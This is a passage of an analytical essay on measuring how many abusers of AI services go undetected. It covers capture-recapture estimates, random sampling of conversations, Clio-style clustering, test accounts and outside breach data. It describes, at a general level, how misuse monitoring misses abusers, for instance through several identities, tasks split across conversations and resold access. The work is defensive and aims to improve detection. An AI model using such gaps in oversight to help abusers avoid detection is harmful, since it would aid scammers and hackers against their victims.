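Premise 3 is that providers catch the remaining abusers less often. To test it, a provider would divide the number of abusers it caught by the number who were active, but it knows only the first number. A survey wouldn't reveal the second. Surveys seriously undercount rare and stigmatised groups, according to *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited*, and fraudsters have no more reason than heroin users to answer honestly.

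### Two overlapping lists

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. This method, called capture–recapture, also works with lists of people.

Suppose two AI providers each search for abusers, and being on one list makes nobody more or less likely to be on the other. Provider A finds 200 abusers and Provider B finds 150, with 30 people on both lists. B has therefore found 15 percent of the people A found. If B finds 15 percent of all abusers, its 150 are 15 percent of the total, which must be 1,000. The general formula is

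N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of people on both. The providers have found 320 different people between them, so the estimate implies that both missed the other 680.

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French hospital study that used this method to count such cases, gives the conditions for using it. Both lists must use the same definition of a case and cover the same place and period. Nobody may join or leave the population during that period, and whoever compares the lists must recognise everyone on both. The lists must be independent, and everyone must have the same chance of getting onto them.

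AI providers would struggle with nearly all of these. If abusers use different names on each service and the providers recognise only 15 of the 30 people they have in common, the estimate doubles to 2,000. It also rises when abusers stick to one service. If half of them used only A and half only B, the lists wouldn't overlap, and the formula would give an infinite number. Displacement makes the estimate too small, because someone who moves to B after A bans him is more likely than other people to be on both lists, which makes the overlap too large.

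### Abusers whom neither provider is likely to catch

The most important condition here is that all abusers are equally likely to be caught, because premise 3 contradicts it. Suppose 950 unskilled abusers and 50 skilled ones use both services. Each provider has a 60 percent chance of catching each unskilled abuser and a 5 percent chance of catching each skilled one. The table gives the average result.

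| | Active | On each provider's list | On both lists | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 950 | 570 | 342 | 152 |
| Skilled | 50 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 572.5 | 342.1 | 197 |

The expected estimate is 572.5 × 572.5 ÷ 342.1, or 958, only 4 percent below the true total of 1,000. But it implies that both providers missed 155 people, which is almost exactly the number of unskilled abusers they missed, so it leaves out nearly all of the 45 skilled abusers who also went undetected. If each skilled abuser does 50 times as much harm as an unskilled one, as in the two-group model, those 45 people do about two thirds of all the harm.

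The providers could estimate each group separately if they could tell the groups apart. With average counts, the formula would then give the right answer for the skilled group, since 2.5 × 2.5 ÷ 0.125 is 50. But in about 88 percent of cases the two lists would have no skilled abuser in common, and the formula would give no answer because it would divide by zero.

### When providers tip each other off

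Providers already pass names to one another, as OpenAI did when it told Anthropic about a repeat offender. Sharing helps them catch people but makes the estimate too low. Suppose A passes 60 of its 200 names to B before B starts looking. B would have found nine of them anyway, so its list grows by 51, from 150 to 201, and the overlap grows from 30 to 81. The estimate falls from 1,000 to 496, although the number of abusers has not changed.

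Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call people referred from one list to another "precaptured". They compare referrals to netting fish, setting some aside and then counting them in the next catch. In one simulation of 200,000 people and three lists, they referred 20 percent of the people on one list and 30 percent of those on another to the third. A model that treated the lists as independent estimated the population at 154,400.

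Statisticians usually respond by adding links between lists to the model, but the data may not show which links are real. Jones and colleagues used English records of 192,551 problem drug users who appeared on lists for treatment, arrest or probation in 2009–10. Four models fitted the records perfectly but put the total at 288,000, 373,200, 404,000 and 927,000.

Providers could avoid much of this if they recorded how they found each person. In the example, they would remove the 60 shared names from both lists, leaving 140 on A's, 141 on B's and 21 on both. The estimate is then 940, and adding the 60 back gives 1,000. The correction works only if the people A reports to B are as easy for B to catch as the rest, but a provider may well share its most serious cases first.

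### One provider's repeat catches

Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture—Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, worked out a formula that a single provider could use, as long as it can catch the same person more than once. Let n be the number of abusers it has caught at least once, f₁ the number it has caught exactly once, and f₂ the number it has caught exactly twice. The total is then at least

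n + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

Suppose a provider's checks flag 400 abusers once, 80 twice and 20 three times over six months. The formula gives 500 + 160,000 ÷ 160, or 1,500 abusers in total. By this estimate, the provider has missed at least 1,000 people, and its detection rate is at most a third.

The formula uses the same reasoning as Bouchard and Tremblay's estimates from Quebec drug arrests. The fewer people turn up a second time, the more have probably never turned up at all. In the simplest case, every abuser gets λ flags on average over the period. Out of N abusers, the provider should flag N × λ × e^−λ exactly once and N × λ² × e^−λ ÷ 2 exactly twice. Squaring the number flagged once and dividing by twice the number flagged twice gives N × e^−λ, the expected number of abusers never flagged. If some abusers are easier to catch than others, the true number missed is larger on average, so the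 formula gives a lower bound.

The bound can still leave out the skilled abusers, who matter most. Suppose the 950 unskilled abusers average one flag each and the 50 skilled ones average 0.05. The formula gives a total of 957, almost the same as the two-list estimate, and again leaves out nearly all of the skilled abusers whom the provider missed.

Chao tested the formula on data from an experiment in which researchers kept 135 wild rabbits in a four-acre enclosure and set traps on 18 consecutive nights. They caught 76 rabbits, 43 of them exactly once and 16 exactly twice, which gives an estimate of 134. Two older methods that assumed all rabbits were equally easy to catch gave 96 and 97. Small samples of Edinburgh's 420 taxis gave less reliable results, with 14 estimates ranging from 253 to 691. Chance can push a single estimate well above the truth, even though the formula is a lower bound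 on average.

Chao assumed a population that nobody joins or leaves, in which each individual's chance of capture stays the same between rounds. She also assumed that most of these chances are small, and recommended at least five rounds. Bans break the constant-chance assumption. A provider that bans people the first time it catches them will rarely catch anyone twice, which makes f₂ very small and the estimate very large.

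Böhning, Kaskasamkul and van der Heijden (2018), in *A modification of Chao’s lower bound estimator in the case of one-inflation*, found the same problem in Dutch police data. In 2009 the police identified 17,662 perpetrators of domestic violence, 15,169 of them only once, and some may have stopped after that first contact. A version of Chao's formula gave an estimate of 117,577 unidentified perpetrators, while a new formula that leaves out f₁ gave 48,527.

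For flags like those in the example, the new formula is n + 2f₂³ ÷ (9f₃²), where f₃ is the number of people caught three times. It gives 784 instead of 1,500. We can't tell from the counts alone which is closer to the truth, because the same pattern appears when some abusers are harder to catch than others. In both cases 784 is a valid lower bound, but 1,500 is valid only if flagged abusers don't quit or lose access after their first flag. If the provider doesn't recognise abusers who return under new names, it also miscounts each of them as several people caught once.

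### Cannabis growers in Quebec

Criminologists have applied these methods to police records. *Estimating the Size of a Criminal Population from Police Records* (van der Heijden, Cruyff and van Houwelingen) estimated the numbers of drunk drivers and illegal gun owners in the Netherlands. *Estimating Risks of Arrest and Criminal Populations* (Bouchard and colleagues, 2019) studied people arrested in Quebec for offences involving amphetamine-type drugs. The 4,989 people arrested were about 12 percent of an estimated population of 42,541. The model adjusted for age, gender and year of first arrest. An AI provider could adjust in the same way for country, product and type of abuse.

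A study of cannabis growers is more useful for testing premise 3. *A Capture–Recapture Model to Estimate the Size of Criminal Populations* (Bouchard, 2007) applied a close relative of Chao's formula to arrests in Quebec from 1998 to 2002. Growers who used hydroponics, in which plants grow in liquid instead of soil, had large, sophisticated sites and a lower risk of arrest than growers in smaller enterprises.

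However, the study estimates only the number of growers at risk of arrest. Growers whom the police had no chance of catching would not affect the estimate, no matter how many there were.

### Random samples of ordinary use

A random sample of all activity on a service includes abuse that no system has flagged. Social media companies use such samples to measure prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks the rules. Facebook (2019) described sampling the content people see and labelling how much of it broke the rules. The company also reports its proactive rate, the share of removed content that it found before any user complained. By 2021 that rate was over 97 percent for hate speech, but Facebook (2021) acknowledged that the rate doesn't measure what the company misses, and called prevalence its most important metric.

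An AI provider could have reviewers label a random sample of conversations, whether or not its classifiers had flagged them. If bans and the share of abusive conversations both fell, abuse would probably have declined, but if bans fell while the share held steady, detection would probably have weakened. The provider could also check how many of the abusers in the sample its ordinary systems had caught. If a sample of 100,000 accounts included 50 abusers and those systems had caught 20, the detection rate would be about 40 percent, give or take 14 points.

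Serious abuse is rare, so the sample has to be very large. If one conversation in 10,000 is abusive, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing none. A sample of a million would contain about 100, give or take 20.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a cheaper method for online platforms. The method samples risky content more often than other content, then weights each item to correct for this. An AI model labels the items, and the designers test it on examples with known answers. The estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over many samples.

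An estimate of misuse can be right on average and still be too low most of the time. Suppose a million conversations include 100 abusive ones, and a classifier flags 10,000 conversations, including 80 of the abusive ones. The provider samples 5,000 of the flagged conversations and 5,000 of the other 990,000. In the flagged group it finds about 40 abusive conversations and counts each one twice, because it sampled half the group, which makes 80. The other group contains the remaining 20, but about nine samples in ten miss them all, so the estimate stays near 80 and covers only the abuse that the classifier already flags. About one sample in ten includes one of the 20, which counts 198 times and raises the estimate to about 278. These occasional high estimates bring the average up to 100.

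AI labelling would make a random sample of a million conversations affordable but would introduce errors. If the labeller wrongly marks one harmless conversation in 1,000 as abusive, the sample will produce about 1,000 false alarms along with the 100 real cases. Human reviewers could check all 1,100 flagged conversations and discard the false alarms, but they couldn't check the 998,900 that the labeller marked harmless.

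Neither people nor AI models can identify abuse that looks harmless. The developer who asked ChatGPT for malware components one at a time would probably pass for an ordinary programmer in any single conversation. Sampling accounts and reading everything each user did would catch more of this abuse, but it costs more and intrudes further on users' privacy.

Prevalence also means something different for a chatbot. Facebook counts how often people see harmful posts, which is fairly close to counting the harm. A scam victim never sees the scammer's conversation with a chatbot, so the share of abusive conversations measures how active abusers are rather than how many people they hurt.

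A provider that starts sampling also has to keep its method stable. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company would use AI tools to help measure prevalence in its next reports. Part of any change in those figures may come from the new tools.

### Grouping conversations that nobody flagged

Reviewers who label a sample need to know what abuse looks like, but grouping similar conversations can expose kinds of abuse that nobody thought to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes an Anthropic system in which an AI model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title. Staff can then look through the groups without reading the conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. The system reconstructed the known topics of almost 20,000 invented chats with 94 percent accuracy.

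When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also led investigators to accounts reselling access to Claude.

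Clio also gives a rough idea of what the classifiers miss. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model score a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers had flagged only 31 percent of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also flagged harmless conversations about CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

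The 31 percent figure isn't a detection rate, because some of the role-play may not have broken any rules. The scores also came from another AI model, which may have missed some of the same things as the classifiers.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't find rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that something is absent. It works best on abuse that many accounts commit in similar ways, so it would probably find a careless reseller sooner than a skilled hacker working alone. Anthropic has since made summaries of interactions part of its ordinary monitoring. That probably catches more abusers, but the more its bans depend on these summaries, the less useful the summaries are as an independent check on the bans.

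### Test accounts

A provider could measure its detection rate directly by having testers open accounts and imitate abusers of different skill levels, without telling the staff who look for abuse. Suppose 50 test accounts write crude scam messages and 50 spread the same work over several identities, and the provider catches 40 of the crude ones and five of the careful ones, for detection rates of 80 and 10 percent. If it also caught 400 real crude scammers and 10 careful ones in that period, it can estimate that about 500 crude scammers and 100 careful ones were active.

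But with only 50 careful test accounts, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 22 percent, so there could be about 45 to 300 careful scammers.

Test accounts measure what premise 3 is about if the testers behave like real abusers. Goldstein and Sastry warn that analysts tend to assume adversaries will misuse a system as the analysts themselves would. In the 1980s, American officials feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but criminals used encryption to hide their activities instead. Testers who copy abusers from threat reports have a similar problem, because those abusers got caught.

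Testers also can't defraud anyone, so no victim will complain about them and no outside investigator will send a tip. The provider may therefore catch test accounts less often than it catches real scammers.

### Detection times and returns after a ban

Time to detection is how long an abuser is active before the provider acts. A scammer caught within an hour does less harm than one caught after a year. But a provider can calculate time to detection only for people it has caught. Suppose it bans 95 abusers after an average of two days. Then it improves its methods and also finds 20 people who have been active for six months. The average rises from two days to about 33, even though detection has improved. Dutch researchers avoided part of this problem by using DNA to follow offenders whom the police had never identified. In the same way, a provider could track suspicious activity that it hasn't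 yet traced to anyone and count those cases as still open.

The return rate, the share of banned abusers who come back, would help to test whether bans remove people or only accounts. But the provider sees only the returns it recognises. OpenAI's system for spotting returning users missed the second account of the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge shooting. If 30 of every 100 banned abusers return and the provider recognises half of them, it will report a return rate of 15 percent. If the reported rate then falls to 10 percent, abusers may be giving up or getting better at disguising themselves.

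The provider could also ban testers, have them return with new names and payment cards, and record how many it recognises. If it recognised half of them, dividing the observed return rate of 15 percent by one half would give the true rate of 30 percent.

### Counts weighted by harm

A provider could weight each ban by the damage done. Suppose it bans 900 petty abusers and 10 serious ones in one period, then 450 and nine in the next. The number of bans falls by about 50 percent, but if a serious abuser counts as 50 petty ones, the weighted total falls by about 36 percent, from 1,400 to 900.

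This corrects for the mix of people the provider catches, but like a plain ban count, it doesn't correct for the people the provider misses. Someone also has to choose the weights, and a provider usually knows little about the damage. The risk score from Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts wouldn't work as a weight, because most of its points don't depend on damage. Victims' losses would make better weights, but police, banks and hospitals would have to supply the figures.

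### The price of resold access

Resellers and thieves sell access to AI models, and the price should rise if enforcement makes access harder to get. Outsiders can track this price without the provider's help. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that journalists study criminal forums, leaked chat logs and purchase records to learn how people misuse AI, and the same sources could include prices.

The most useful figure would be the resale price of access relative to what the provider charges. If $100 worth of access sells for $20, somebody else is probably paying the bill. If it sells for $130, buyers are paying $30 extra to get past the provider's checks. Comparing providers would help identify why a price changed. If the price of access to one company's model triples after a crackdown while the price for a rival's stays the same, the crackdown has probably made accounts scarcer. If both prices triple,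 demand may have risen everywhere.

Prices can also mislead. Many buyers may be harmless customers in countries that the provider doesn't serve, and a popular new model could raise prices without any increase in abuse. A good open-weight model could lower them without any change in enforcement. Sellers may also not supply the model they advertise, as when the sellers of cheap "Claude" access secretly used a different model, and buyers who know this will pay less.

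A high price doesn't prove that harm is low either. An extra $40 a month might deter someone experimenting with scams, but not a hacker demanding $2 million. If higher prices drive out the people who earn least, they add to the selection toward more profitable abuse.

### Harm that outsiders record

Police, regulators and victims can record harm no matter which model the abuser used, including an open-weight one. For example, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access"), from Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (2026), gives monthly counts of the breaches that companies reported to the regulator.

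| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Number of people affected unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 197 |

The total of 2,094 is well above the 1,256 for the whole of the previous financial year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Daily reports rose fivefold between September and October, soon after the start of the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC described. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator's table does not separate them from attacks made without it.

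The number of reports may have grown much faster than the number of attacks. When a company stores customer data with a contractor, both may report the same breach. On 13 November an attack on KARTE, a service run by the Japanese company Plaid, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each had filed a report, that one attack would have produced more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October. The same article cites a survey by MM Research Institute that found 52 breaches at providers of cloud services for businesses in November, up from fewer than ten a month until the summer.

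The regulator's figures also leave out government bodies and industries, such as finance and telecoms, that report through other ministries, and the figures for the latest months are preliminary. The three-to-five-day reporting deadline starts when a company discovers a breach, so an intrusion that began in July can appear in the October figures.

These figures would be a better check on AI misuse if the regulator grouped reports by attack instead of by company. Monthly figures for leaks that involve no hacking, such as lost laptops, would show whether companies had become more willing to report. Investigators could also examine a random sample of breaches for signs of AI use, though they would miss attackers who cleaned up their code. If AI-assisted breaches kept rising while every provider banned fewer hackers, the number of bans would be a poor guide to harm.

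### What providers could publish

Some of these measures would help abusers if providers published them in full. A scammer who learned that a provider catches 80 percent of those who use one account but 10 percent of those who use several identities would know to use several identities.

| Measure | Safe to publish | Better to show only to an outside auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Capture–recapture estimates | The estimated total, its range and the assumptions | Names on the lists and how each provider found them |
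| Prevalence | The share of abusive conversations by broad type, with sample size and error rates | Examples that the labellers missed |
| Clustering | New kinds of abuse, once the provider can detect them | What the classifiers currently miss |
| Test accounts | An average detection rate, some months late | The rate for each tactic |
| Time to detection | The trend across all abuse | Typical times for each kind of abuse |
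| Return rate | The share who return and the share of test returns recognised | The clues that link old and new accounts |
| Counts weighted by harm | The total and the weights | Details that identify victims |
| Price of access | Changes in price over time | Names of resellers |

Outside counts of harm are mostly public already, and publishing them tells abusers little about how a provider detects them.

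The detection rate for each tactic is the hardest case, because it would test premise 3 most directly. An auditor could see the full results and publish only whether the provider had become better or worse at catching the most careful testers. Even a full release might help skilled abusers less than it seems, since they can already open throwaway accounts to find out what gets them banned. Unskilled abusers who haven't run such tests would learn the most.
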